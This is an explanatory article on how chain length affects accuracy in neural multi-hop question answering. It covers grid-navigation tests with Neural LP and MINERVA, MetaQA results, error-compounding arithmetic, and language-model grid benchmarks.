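# Reasoning-chain length and accuracy in neural multi-hop question answering

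## What a hop is and how chain length is tested

Multi-hop question answering requires a system to link several facts, in order, to answer one question. Researchers use it to study how neural networks combine information. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The systems range from small networks that learn a single collection of film facts to large language models, which learn to continue text and can answer questions on almost any subject. Researchers have long asked whether these systems become less accurate as the number of linked facts grows, and how much of any decline comes from the length of the chain itself.

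Take the question "In what year was the father of the director of *Jaws* born?" Answering it takes three facts:

- (*Jaws*, director, Steven Spielberg)
- (Steven Spielberg, father, Arnold Spielberg)
- (Arnold Spielberg, birth year, 1917)

The intermediate answers are Steven Spielberg and his father, Arnold Spielberg, and the final answer is 1917. The question names neither man, so a system has to find the first before it can look for the second. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) calls this kind of intermediate answer a "bridge entity". The question adds one link to an example in *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) that asks for the director's birth year.

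### Chains and proofs

Each line above is a triple, made up of two entities and the relation between them. A knowledge base is a store of such triples. In *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer*, Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2017) treat it as a graph, with a point for every entity and a labelled arrow for every fact, so answering a question means following the right arrows. They also add a reversed copy of each arrow so that a program can go back if it has followed a wrong one.

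A hop is a step from one entity to another through a single fact, whether the system reads that fact or recalls it from training. Chain length is the number of hops a question is designed to require. The *Jaws* question has a chain length of three.

The number of hops a question needs depends on which facts the knowledge base holds. Das and colleagues give the example of asking with whom Malala Yousafzai shared her Nobel Peace Prize. Their program can answer in two hops, going from Yousafzai to the 2014 prize and from the prize to Kailash Satyarthi. If the knowledge base had a relation "shared a Nobel Prize with", the same question would take one hop. In principle, adding a direct relation for every useful combination would eliminate long chains, but Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2017) point out in *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* that the number of combined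 relations grows very rapidly as the hops increase.

Researchers also count hops differently. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) defines a hop as one distinct document from which the model takes evidence, however much it takes. If a single article about Steven Spielberg contained all three facts in the *Jaws* chain, the question would have one hop under that definition, but three if each fact counted as a hop. "Three-hop" scores from different tests may therefore not be comparable.

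A hop can lead to several entities. MetaQA, Zhang and colleagues' set of questions about films, includes the three-hop question "Who acted in the films directed by the director of The Road?" The path runs from the film to its director, then to the director's other films, then to their actors. A director usually has several films and a film has many actors, so a question like this has many correct answers.

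Some tests ask for a logical proof instead of an entity. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, give a model a list of facts and if-then rules, then ask which of several candidate statements follows from them. In one example, Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, anyone with both properties is a mammal, and no mammal is a bird, so Alice is not a bird. The rule about mammals needs two premises, which gives the proof the shape of a tree. Researchers measure such a proof by its depth, the number of steps on its longest branch, which is two in this example.

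A proof can use many more rules than its depth suggests. If "has fur" and "is a vertebrate" each needed a further rule, the depth would rise to three, but the proof would use four rules. If every rule had two premises and every branch ran to full length, a proof of depth 10 would use 1,023 rules. Proofs in real tests are smaller. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) write problems as small programs in the logic language Prolog. They guarantee one branch of the stated depth and choose the lengths of the others at random up to that limit. Even so, a proof of depth 10 normally requires more steps than a chain of 10 hops.

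### Scores, guesses and shortcuts

A system that works over a knowledge base usually returns a ranked list of entities, and Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the top-ranked entity is correct. Tests of language models more often report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

Either figure means little without the chance level, the score from guessing. Al-Negheimish and colleagues pair each program with one statement it proves and one it does not, so guessing gets 50%. Wang and colleagues include exactly one provable statement among their candidates, so guessing among four candidates would get 25%.

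The chance level can also change with chain length. Detkov and colleagues show a model a random network of 50 to 60 points with about three links each and ask it to name any point exactly *k* hops from a given start. In a network of 55 points, about 3 lie one hop away and about 8 lie two hops away. A blind guess would therefore succeed about 5% of the time at one hop and 14% at two, even though the two-hop task is harder to do properly.

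A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without following the intended chain. For example, someone asked for the country of the city that is home to the University of Oslo does not need to look up the city, because the university's name contains it. Detkov and colleagues discard chains in which an entity appears in the name of an earlier one. They also discard chains in which two entities that are not neighbours have a direct link in Wikidata, the public knowledge base that supplies their facts. A system can also memorise a film and an answer that occurred together in the training questions and skip the steps between them. Zhang and colleagues note that many of their own test questions allow this.

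Distractors, which are facts or rules in the input that the answer does not need, make shortcuts less useful. Detkov and colleagues mix sixteen decoy chains into the prompt, all with the same relations as the real one. A model that recognised only the last relation in the question would have seventeen possible endings to choose from and would pick the right one about 6% of the time. Al-Negheimish and colleagues instead include only rules and facts that belong to the proof, so their prompts get longer as the proofs get deeper.

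### What independent errors would predict

The simplest prediction of accuracy on long chains assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the system never repairs an error. If the system gets each step right with probability *p*, its accuracy after *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula as an illustration in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and state that both assumptions are simplifications.

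| Chance of getting a step right | Accuracy after 10 steps | Accuracy after 50 steps | First length with accuracy below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 60.5% | 69 steps |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 7.7% | 14 steps |

A fifty-step chain with 0.99 accuracy per step has almost the same overall accuracy as a ten-step chain with 0.95. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that with an error rate of ε per step, accuracy over n steps is exactly (1 − ε)ⁿ and never more than e^(−εn). For small error rates, accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the error rate times the number of steps, which is 0.5 in both cases. Cutting the error rate to a fifth allows chains about five times as long at the same accuracy. A test of one or two steps can barely distinguish the two systems, although at fifty steps the first is right about 61% of the time and the second about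 8%.

Measured curves can lie above this line because a system corrects an error or guesses the right answer after a wrong step. Shortcuts have the same effect, since a system that skips intermediate steps has fewer chances to make an error.

If a system guesses whenever it loses the chain, and guesses succeed with probability *c*, its accuracy is *pⁿ* + (1 − *pⁿ*)*c*. On a balanced yes-or-no test, the 7.7% in the table becomes 54%. As chains get longer, accuracy falls toward the chance level instead of zero.

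Averaging over questions of unequal difficulty also raises the accuracy curve. Ord (2025) makes this point about long software tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, and the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose half the questions have a per-step success probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.90. Using the average of 0.945 for every question would give 6% accuracy after fifty steps, but the actual accuracy would be about 31%, nearly all of it from the easier half. A curve that falls more slowly than the formula therefore does not prove that the system repairs its errors.

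Real curves can also lie below the line because later steps may be harder than early ones. The input and the system's own working grow longer, which makes the needed fact harder to pick out. An error can also cause later steps to fail, so a mistake that the system might have corrected, or that would not have affected the answer by itself, leads to a wrong answer.

How much weight that last explanation deserves depends on what *p* means. Strictly, per-step accuracy is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right. The chance of a chain with no errors is then the product of the per-step accuracies, whether or not errors are independent. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) starts its analysis of multi-hop questions from this identity. What happens after the first error doesn't affect the product, because each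 per-step accuracy assumes that all earlier steps were right.

In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fit a value of *p* to accuracies at several lengths and call *pⁿ* an optimistic estimate because an error corrupts everything after it. But they define *p* as the chance of a correct step from a correct state, and under that definition their reason does not work. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) handle the point more carefully in *The Deterministic Horizon*. They let the error rate rise with depth even when the history is correct, and this rise pushes their predicted curve below *pⁿ*. Errors that cause further errors still matter in practice because they make repair less likely, but they mainly bring accuracy down towards *pⁿ* from above.

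### Three conditions that separate the tests

Two tests with the same chain length can differ in where the facts are. The facts may be in the prompt (the text that a language model receives with the question), in an external knowledge base that the system searches, as in MetaQA, or in the model's weights, in which case the model has to recall them from training. Depending on the location, a system may misread the facts in the prompt, follow the wrong link in the knowledge base, or fail to recall a fact. Detkov and colleagues directly compare questions with facts in the prompt and questions answered from memory. For questions from memory, they keep a chain only if the model answers each of its single-hop questions correctly, so a wrong answer to the full question cannot come from simply not knowing a fact.

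Tests also differ in whether they allow written reasoning, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. When written reasoning is allowed, the model can write down that Spielberg directed *Jaws* and then read that sentence back when it looks for his father. Each hop becomes a fairly small task, and a researcher can check the steps as well as the answer. Without written reasoning, the network has to complete the whole chain before it produces the first word of its answer, using the same fixed number of layers, or successive stages of calculation, for six hops as for one. The extreme case of allowing written reasoning is a reasoning model, which is trained specifically to write long intermediate steps. Even these models have a limit on how much they can write, so they may run out of room on a very long problem before they reach an answer.

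Finally, some tests use longer chains than those in training, which is known as length extrapolation. A network that trains on chains of up to three hops and then does well on three-hop questions may have learned a separate routine for each length. Success at six hops would be better evidence that it has learned a step it can repeat. Researchers can test this cleanly only when they control the training data. Nobody knows exactly which chains were in a large language model's training text, so a drop in accuracy at ten hops may reflect unfamiliar length, greater difficulty, or both.

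Most tests that control these conditions are synthetic, meaning that a program generates the facts and questions. This makes the right answer certain and allows any number of questions at any chosen length, whereas long chains are rare and hard to collect from real text. The facts can also be made unfamiliar. Detkov and colleagues replace real names with invented ones when they put facts in the prompt, and Wang and colleagues use made-up words for the properties in their rules, so a model cannot answer from what it learned in training about Spielberg or mammals. However, synthetic questions are less like ordinary ones, where facts may be ambiguous or missing and more than one chain may lead to the answer.

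## Following directions on a 16 by 16 grid

One of the simplest synthetic tests of long chains uses a square grid and a list of compass directions. Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017) added it to the experiments in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* because the rules their program had learned so far were at most three relations long, and they wanted to know whether it could learn longer ones.

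Each of the grid's 256 cells is an entity in the knowledge base, which lists each cell's neighbours and their directions, including diagonals. The fact North((1,2),(1,1)) means that cell (1,2) is directly north of cell (1,1), so a step north adds one to the second coordinate. A question gives a start cell and a query that combines several directions, such as North_SouthWest, and the answer is the cell where the path ends.

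Take the query North_North_East_NorthEast and the start cell (3,4):

1. North leads to (3,5).
2. North leads to (3,6).
3. East leads to (4,6).
4. NorthEast leads to (5,7), which is the answer.

(Yang and colleagues also print the fact SouthEast((0,2),(1,1)), which cannot follow the same convention, since it would put a south-eastern neighbour further north. This probably doesn't matter, because the program has to learn what each direction does anyway.)

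Yang and colleagues make training and test examples by picking a cell at random and following a query from it. They sort the queries into four classes by path length, from 2 to 10, and measure how often the program finds the right cell in each class.

### Neural LP: following an arrow by multiplying matrices

Their program is called Neural LP, short for neural logic programming. It represents a cell as a list of 256 numbers, with a one in that cell's own position and zeros elsewhere. It represents each direction as a matrix, here a table of zeros and ones with 256 rows and 256 columns. A one in row *i* and column *j* means that cell *i* lies in that direction from cell *j*. Multiplying the North matrix by the list for (3,4) gives the list for (3,5), so a hop becomes a multiplication. The whole worked query is then

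*M*(NorthEast) × *M*(East) × *M*(North) × *M*(North) × *v*

where *v* is the list for the start cell and the rightmost matrix acts first. The North matrix has only 240 ones, because the 16 cells on the top edge have no northern neighbour. If a path leaves the board, the product is all zeros and no cell gets a score.

The hard part is learning which matrices to multiply. With eight directions there are 4,096 possible rules of length four and more than a billion of length ten. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, and a choice between North and East is all or nothing. Neural LP therefore doesn't choose. At each step it mixes all the matrices, each with its own weight, and the weights add up to one. This is soft attention. In simplified form, the result after step *t* is

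*u*(*t*) = [*a*₁*M*₁ + *a*₂*M*₂ + … ] × *u*(*t* − 1)

where the *a*'s are the weights for that step. A small recurrent network, which carries a summary of its earlier steps forward, produces them from the query. It also produces a second set of weights, which determine how much each earlier result contributes to the next step, and a last set that blends the results of all the steps into the final scores. With this last set the program can learn rules of different lengths. Training adjusts the network so that the correct cell's score rises. Afterwards a researcher can recover the learned rules by multiplying the weights along each sequence of directions.

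Neural LP learned rules of length 6 to 8 accurately on the grid. It also handled long rules better than Iterative Structural Gradient (ISG), an older method that alternates between adjusting the weights of its rules and adding new ones. But ISG was weak even on short rules. On UMLS, a small biomedical knowledge base, Yang and colleagues found that with rules of at most two relations, the right answer was among Neural LP's top ten 92.0% of the time and among ISG's 43.5% of the time. Beating ISG at length 8 is therefore only modest evidence about long chains.

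Soft choices can blur the result over many steps. Suppose the right rule is ten steps north, and at each step the network gives North a weight of 0.9 and splits the other 0.1 evenly among the remaining seven directions. The exact rule then gets a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Away from the edges, the right cell still has more than four times the score of any other, so the answer is correct. If the weight on North is only 0.5, the scores are concentrated around four rows north of the start, and the right cell's score is close to zero. Spreading out the second set of weights has a similar effect because it mixes paths of different lengths.

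So blur does no harm while the weights stay sharp, but longer rules need sharper weights. Yang and colleagues keep the weights soft even after training, because they treat them as degrees of confidence in several rules at once. This makes sense for a question like "where did this person marry?", which several rules can help to answer. On the grid, each query has only one correct destination from a given start, so spreading confidence over rules that lead elsewhere has no benefit.

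### MINERVA: choosing one edge at a time

Das and colleagues took the same grid and replaced the soft mixture with a definite choice. Their program, MINERVA, is an agent that stands on one cell at a time and picks one outgoing arrow. At each step it works as follows:

1. An LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Neural LP also uses, updates a vector that summarises the moves so far and the cells visited.
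2. A small network combines this history with the current cell and the query.
3. The result gives every outgoing arrow a score, which depends on the arrow's label and on the cell it leads to.
4. The program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one arrow at random.

Every cell also has a "no-op" arrow that leads back to itself. The walk has a fixed number of steps, so an agent that arrives early can use the no-op to stay where it is.

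MINERVA learns by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it ends on the right cell and 0 otherwise, and it is not shown the path. After each batch of walks, training raises the probability of the moves in walks that earned more than the running average reward. Das and colleagues run 20 walks per training example and add a term that encourages the agent to keep trying varied paths.

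The MINERVA paper reports that on the grid, MINERVA was much more robust than Neural LP on queries with longer paths, with "minimal degradation" even for the longest in the data. When the agent had no history and knew only the query and its current cell, its accuracy was 0.23 for path lengths 2 to 4 and 0.04 for lengths 8 to 10.

For the query North_SouthWest, an agent on (7,8) should go north if it started there, but south-west if it has just arrived from (7,7). Without a memory, it can't tell which to do, and it can't count its moves to know when to stop. A random mixture of moving and staying will sometimes end on the right cell, which may be why the agent did much better on short paths than a blind guess among 256 cells (0.4%).

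MINERVA's success on long paths is still a little surprising, because a reward given only at the end is hard to find by chance. Of the 64 possible walks of two moves in eight directions, three end at the cell two rows directly north of the start. Of the roughly one billion walks of ten moves, about 1 in 120,000 ends at the cell ten rows directly north. With 20 walks per example, an untrained agent would reach that cell about once in 6,000 examples. Neural LP has an advantage because it adds up all the walks at once, so even a tiny score for the right cell is enough to show which weights to raise. It also trains on the logarithm of the score, which magnifies small values. Das and colleagues don't explain how their agent found its long paths, but many of the "long" questions may not have needed long walks.

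### What path length measures on the grid

Yang and colleagues define path length as the "Hamming distance" between the start and end cells. They presumably mean the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cells, since their lengths go up to 10. Hamming distance is the number of coordinates that differ, which can't exceed two on a grid.

If path length is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the start and end cells, then path length, the number of directions in the query and the number of hops the question needs are three different quantities. The worked query has four directions and ends two columns and three rows from the start, so its path length is five, but two steps north-east and one step north reach the same cell in three hops. The paper's example North_SouthWest is equivalent to a single step west. Because moves can be diagonal, an end cell four rows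 from the start takes four moves to reach, and so does one that is four rows and four columns away. Their path lengths are 4 and 8, so a question in the shortest class can need as many hops as one in the longest.

Neither system has to follow the route given in the query. MINERVA receives its reward for reaching the target cell by any route, and Neural LP's score for a cell includes every rule that leads to it. Accuracy in the 8-to-10 class therefore covers walks of four to ten hops.

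The order of the directions hardly matters. North then East leads to the same cell as East then North. The exceptions occur at the edges, where one order can leave the board while another stays on it. From (7,15), on the top row, North_SouthWest fails at its first step, but south-west and then north leads to (6,15). If no two directions in a query are even partly opposed, these exceptions can't occur, because every order stays within the rectangle between start and end. A program only has to learn a net displacement, such as "two columns east and three rows north". By contrast, order matters in questions about people, where the director's father and the father's director are different people.

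Each step also has only one outcome. For example, only one cell is directly north of (3,4). A program on the grid therefore never has to keep a growing set of intermediate answers, as it does on MetaQA's film questions, or choose which of them to pursue.

**Does the program receive separate directions?** A human reader can see the path in the name North_North_East_NorthEast. The descriptions of both systems suggest that the programs can't. In Neural LP a query is a relation, and the network receives the same query vector at every step. MINERVA likewise has one learned vector for each relation, including the query's. Neither paper says outright how it encodes the grid queries, but Yang and colleagues present the task as a test of learning rules. If the network received the directions one by one, there would be little rule left to learn. So the most likely reading is that each query is one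 composite label, and that the program has to work out its meaning from pairs of start and end cells. (Both systems have another encoder for questions in ordinary words. It averages the word vectors, so it would lose the order of the directions.)

With composite labels, the task tests whether a program can discover a walk that fits a label and repeat it from other start cells, rather than whether it can follow instructions. In principle, one example is enough to determine the displacement, since (3,4) and (5,7) differ by two columns and three rows whatever the label is called. Finding the moves that produce that displacement is harder, and becomes more difficult with distance.

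Yang and colleagues describe a single procedure for training and test examples and mention no held-out length. With composite labels, holding out a length would make little sense, because training would never adjust the vectors of labels it didn't include. The grid results therefore don't measure length extrapolation. Measuring it requires a program that reads the parts of a chain separately, as in StepGame, a 2022 test in which models train on short chains of spatial relations and are then tested on longer ones.

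### Longer chains in real knowledge bases

MINERVA's makers also claim that it can handle long chains in general. The nearest thing to a controlled test of this on real facts is Countries, a data set that Bouchard, Singh and Trouillon designed in 2015. It has 272 entities, and the question is always which region a country lies in, for example that Egypt is in Africa. The knowledge base leaves out the direct answer, and three versions of the task leave out progressively more:

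- In S1 the program can go from the country to its subregion and from there to the region, which takes two hops.
- In S2 the subregion is missing too, so the program has to go to a neighbouring country and use that country's region. This also takes two hops.
- In S3 the neighbours' regions are missing as well, so the path runs from the country to a neighbour, to the neighbour's subregion and then to the region. This takes three hops.

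Das and colleagues score the systems by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. ComplEx, ConvE and DistMult are embedding methods, which learn a vector for every entity and relation and score a possible fact from those vectors, without following a path through the graph.

| System | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 100.0 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
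| Neural LP | 100.0 | 75.1 | 92.2 |
| ConvE | 100.0 | 99.0 | 86.0 |
| ComplEx | 99.4 | 88.0 | 48.4 |
| DistMult | 97.9 | 69.2 | 15.8 |

The walkers clearly hold up better than the embedding methods when only the three-hop path is left, but their scores don't follow the number of hops. MINERVA and Neural LP both lose accuracy from S1 to S2, which have the same chain length, and then improve on S3, which has a longer one. The drop is probably because neighbours are unreliable evidence. Egypt borders Libya, but it also borders Israel, which is in Asia. MINERVA's rise from S2 to S3 is about the size of its variation between runs (2.4 points on S2), so it may mean nothing. Neural LP's 17-point rise is far too large to be variation between runs, and hop count can't explain it. The test set also has only 24 questions.

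Three hops is also the longest path that Das and colleagues allow on any of their real data. They set the limit to two hops on UMLS and on Kinship, a data set of family relations, and to three on the larger WN18RR (from a dictionary), NELL-995 (from web text) and FB15K-237 (from the Freebase knowledge base). One hop was enough on WikiMovies, a set of film questions, which they concede is "not the best testbed" for multi-hop reasoning. Yang and colleagues used a limit of two on their large knowledge bases. So all the evidence that either system can follow a chain of more than three hops comes from the grid.

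Real data also contain relations with many correct answers, such as "who plays this instrument?", whereas a cell on the grid has at most one neighbour in a given direction. On FB15K-237, MINERVA's top answer was right for 21.7% of questions and ConvE's for 31.3%. Das and colleagues attribute much of the gap to relations with many correct answers, which make up 54% of the validation questions. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the scoring counts only one of these answers as the target each time.

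Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk with Dual Agents for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, set out to test the walkers on longer paths. They argue that programs like MINERVA depend on short paths and miss the target as paths get longer. They attribute this partly to the reward at the end, which treats every move in a failed walk as a mistake even if most were sensible.

Their own system, CURL, first groups entities with similar vectors into clusters. One agent, Giant, then walks from cluster to cluster, while another, Dwarf, walks from entity to entity as MINERVA does. The agents share their histories. When one reaches its target, the other receives part of its reward, in proportion to how well their positions match at that step. This gives Dwarf some guidance along the way.

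The long-path test used NELL-995. A search for short paths between the two ends of each fact ran 50 times for each task, and the links on any path it found with fewer than three hops were deleted. On the three tasks plotted, CURL beat MINERVA at every path length, with the widest gap at length 5.

This is better evidence about long chains than the grid, because the facts are real and the short routes are mostly gone. But deleting the links on short paths also thins out the graph and removes any longer paths that used them, so the questions become harder in ways other than length. The MINERVA run that CURL beat may also have been weak. On the ordinary version of NELL-995, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' rerun of MINERVA ranked the right answer first 58.8% of the time, compared with the 66.3% that Das and colleagues had reported and 66.7% for CURL. The two MINERVA runs may not have used identical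 test sets, but a gap this large makes it hard to say how much CURL's second agent contributes.

### Language models that follow moves in text

A language model receives the directions as words, in order, so the composite label is no longer a problem. It also has to apply them to a board that first appears in the prompt.

Following directions one move at a time has been easy for language models for years. In *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025), GPT-4 predicted the result of a single move on a 16 by 16 text grid with 100% accuracy when the prompt described the rules in detail, and GPT-3.5 reached 99%.

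The task in *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the 2017 task. A model is given a small maze, written as lines of characters with numbered rows and columns, and a list of 5, 10, 15 or 20 moves, and it must report its position after every move. Walls make the task stricter than the open board because a blocked move leaves the player where it is, so the model can't rely on adding up the directions. For example, if there is a wall directly north of the start, North then East moves the player one cell, but East then North may move it two.

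Across the four lengths combined, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the correct final position 99.8% of the time and GPT-6.1 82.1%. Among smaller open models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reached 72.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct 4.0%, while guessing would score less than 3%. The two Qwen models share an architecture, but the Thinking model writes out its reasoning before it answers and the Instruct model answers directly. Tracking a position over many moves seems to depend heavily on being able to write it down, although the two models were also trained differently.

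The pooled scores hide how accuracy changes with length, but Zhang, Tan and colleagues give some detail for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on boards from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. Reading the board as text, it made a new error on 11.0% of moves, meaning that the position it reported didn't follow from its own previous one. If errors were spread evenly, only 56% of sequences would be free of them after five moves. In the 20-move sequences the figure was 83.7%. The errors must therefore bunch together, with many sequences going smoothly and others going wrong repeatedly. (A jump back to the right cell also counts as a new error, which adds to the bunching.)

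*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements by number of steps. Its grids have two, three or four dimensions and 252 or 256 cells, about as many as the 2017 board. The prompt gives the starting grid, the rules and a list of events, and the model has to write out the complete final grid in one response, without tools. There are eight kinds of event, including moving objects until they hit an obstacle, reflecting a region and recolouring a connected patch. Chapra and colleagues' test is similar but uses a 3 by 3 grid.

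Xu and colleagues tested six models on 192 problems at each of six lengths: 0, 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64 events. With no events, all six copied the grid almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right on 95% of problems with one event and 13% with 64. Claude 5 Sonnet, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had similar scores after one event, but by eight events Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 were well behind.

If every event had an independent 5% chance of ruining the grid, accuracy after 64 events would be about 4%. The measured accuracy was 13%, probably partly because some events are easier than others. Over the four longest lengths, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79 of 96 problems when the events recoloured connected patches, 41 of 96 when they moved objects, and 17 of 96 when they grew or eroded a region layer by layer. Of these, moving objects is the most similar to walking on a grid.

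Exact match is also a strict measure for a grid of 256 cells. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong grids after 16 events had at most five wrong cells. After 64 events, such near misses were uncommon.

Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* gives a very different impression of the same kind of ability. Its problems describe a board with a few particles and a list of 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 moves and rotations, then ask for one fact, such as where a particle is or which way it faces. GPT-5.4 answered 99% of the 330 problems correctly, while o3 scored 76.67% and 19 of the 33 models on the leaderboard scored below 16%. Snorkel AI doesn't split the scores by length, but if the problems are spread evenly over the five lengths, GPT-5.4 must have scored at least about 94% at 200 actions, even if all its mistakes were there.

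An older model handled up to 200 actions almost perfectly on SnorkelSpatial, while GPT-5.6 Sol mostly failed after 64 events on Grid-Bench. The difference is in how much a model has to keep track of. In Grid-Bench, all of the roughly 250 cells must be right at the end, and one event can change many of them. In SnorkelSpatial, the answer is one property of one or two objects, and many of the listed actions don't affect it. To find which way a particle faces, for example, a model can ignore all moves and the other particles' rotations, and add up that particle's rotation angles in any order.

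## Questions of one to three hops over a knowledge base

A hop from an actor or a film can lead to many entities at once, unlike a move on the grid. The usual test for chains of such hops is MetaQA, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2017 with their system, VRN.

MetaQA's knowledge base holds 134,741 facts with nine relations, such as director, release year and genre. Every fact has a film at one end. The more than 400,000 questions come in three sets:

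- **One hop:** "What films did Dolly Parton star in?"
- **Two hops:** "Who wrote the movies acted by James Madio?" The path runs from the actor to the films and from the films to their writers.
- **Three hops:** "Who directed films that share actors with the film Last Passenger?" The path runs from the film to its actors, then to their other films, then to the directors.

The one-hop questions come from WikiMovies, the older collection on which MINERVA needed only one step. Zhang and colleagues designed 21 types of two-hop question and 15 types of three-hop question, with about ten wordings for each type, and used a program to fill in the names. Most two-hop types start from a person. All three-hop types start from a film, because Zhang and colleagues found questions like "The directors of the movies acted by X have directed which movies?" too confusing.

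A system trains on questions and answers and must infer the path, but not its length. VRN is given the maximum number of hops, and Zhang and colleagues also matched the comparison memory network's number of reading steps to the question set.

| System | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRN | 97.5 | 89.9 | 62.5 |
| Subgraph embedding | 95.7 | 81.8 | 28.4 |
| Key-value memory network | 95.8 | 25.1 | 10.1 |
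| Supervised embedding | 54.4 | 29.1 | 28.9 |

If VRN made independent errors at its one-hop rate, its Hits@1 score would be 95.1% at two hops and 92.7% at three. Its actual three-hop score is 30 points lower, so accumulated one-hop errors cannot explain the whole drop.

### Paths and separate facts

VRN, short for variational reasoning network, first collects every entity that lies within the allowed number of hops of the film or person in the question. These are the candidate answers. It then works outwards from the start and computes a vector for each candidate from the candidate's "parents", the entities one step nearer the start:

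*g*(candidate) = average over parents of σ(*V* × [*g*(parent), relation])

Here "relation" is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks how the parent and the candidate are related, *V* is a table of learned weights, and σ is a simple function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The starting entity's vector is all zeros, so the calculation doesn't use entity names. A candidate's vector reflects only the relations on the paths that lead to it, so a pattern learned around one film applies to any other. VRN also turns the question into a vector and picks the candidate whose vector matches it best as the answer.

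If a question is about films with the same genre and director as a given film, two paths lead to *Killing Them Softly*, one through the genre Crime and the other through the director Andrew Dominik. The vector for *Killing Them Softly* combines both paths, so it differs from the vector for a film that shares only the genre. VRN computes Dominik's vector once and reuses it for all his films, so the amount of computation grows with the number of facts in the neighbourhood, which grows much more slowly than the number of paths.

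The averaging may be part of the problem at three hops. Two hops from an actor pass only through that actor's films, but two hops from a film can reach every other film in the same language, and a third hop reaches everybody who worked on them. If a writer has thirty films in this neighbourhood and only one has the right director, the right path contributes a thirtieth of the average. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the sharp drop from two hops to three.

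VRN can also predict which entity a question is about. When Zhang and colleagues labelled that entity in only 5% of the training questions, VRN scored 82.0 at one hop, 75.6 at two and 38.3 at three. The one-hop and two-hop scores are both 84% of what they were with full labels, as one would expect from an error that can happen only once, at the start. The three-hop score is only 61% of its full-label value. VRN uses the answers to training questions to improve its prediction of the starting entity, and Zhang and colleagues found that this helped much less at three hops.

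The key-value memory network had the best published results on WikiMovies before VRN. It stores facts as a table of records. The key of a record is typically an entity and a relation, and the value is the entity at the other end of the relation. The network compares the question's vector with every key, takes an average of the values weighted by how well their keys match, adds the result to the question's vector and reads the table again.

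This works well for one hop, because the question contains both the entity and the relation in the key. For the question about James Madio's writers, the first read has to find his films and the second has to find their writers. The records of films' writers don't include Madio, so the second read's only link to him is the result of the first, a blend of the vectors of all his films. The second read has to use this blend to pick out the right writers from all the writer records in the table. In VRN, a writer's vector already depends on the route from Madio.

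Zhang and colleagues offer a more tentative reason for the collapse, "perhaps due to explosion of relevant knowledge items". They filled the memory with all facts within three hops of the starting entity, apparently for every question length. If so, a crowded memory can't be the whole explanation, because the network got 95.8% on one-hop questions with an equally crowded memory.

Part of the collapse also seems to come from how the network was built or trained. *UniKGQA* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports scores of 96.2, 82.7 and 48.9 for the same kind of network on one-, two- and three-hop questions. The network still loses about half its accuracy by three hops, but the fall to 10.1 overstates the weakness of the design.

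### How later systems closed the gap

Later systems also moved along the graph but improved how the question guides each step. Jiang and colleagues' UniKGQA gives the entity in the question a score of 1 and every other entity 0. At each step, a language model compares the question with the name of each relation. Each entity then collects the matches on the facts that point to it, weighted by the previous score of the entity at the other end, so a fact counts only if the system has already reached that other entity. After as many steps as the question has hops, the system answers with the entity that has the highest score. Neural LP's matrix multiplications on the grid worked in much the same way, but UniKGQA takes questions in ordinary language.

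In *Domain Specific Question Answering Over Knowledge Graphs Using Logical Programming*, Madani, Joseph and Srihari (2023) trained T5-small, a small language model, to translate questions into Prolog queries, which an ordinary program then ran. For example, "the movies written by [Hilary Brougher] were directed by who?" becomes two conditions, one that finds the films she wrote and one that finds their directors. If the translation is right, the program makes no mistakes at any chain length.

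| System | Training questions | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraftNet (2018) | all | 97.0 | 94.8 | 77.7 |
| TransferNet (2021) | all | 97.5 | 100 | 100 |
| TransferNet | one per template | 96.5 | 97.5 | 90.1 |
| UniKGQA (2022) | all | 97.5 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| UniKGQA | one per template | 97.1 | 98.2 | 92.6 |
| T5-small with Prolog (2023) | 250 in total | 98.7 | 97.8 | 100 |
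| T5-small with Prolog | 1,000 in total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

By 2021, accuracy with full training data no longer fell as the number of hops increased, and one-hop questions had become the hardest. The one-hop result is probably a quirk of that question set, which has a different origin from the others. Jiang and colleagues attribute the high scores to how little there is to learn. The knowledge base has only nine relations, and the three-hop questions use 150 templates, averaging 761 training questions each.

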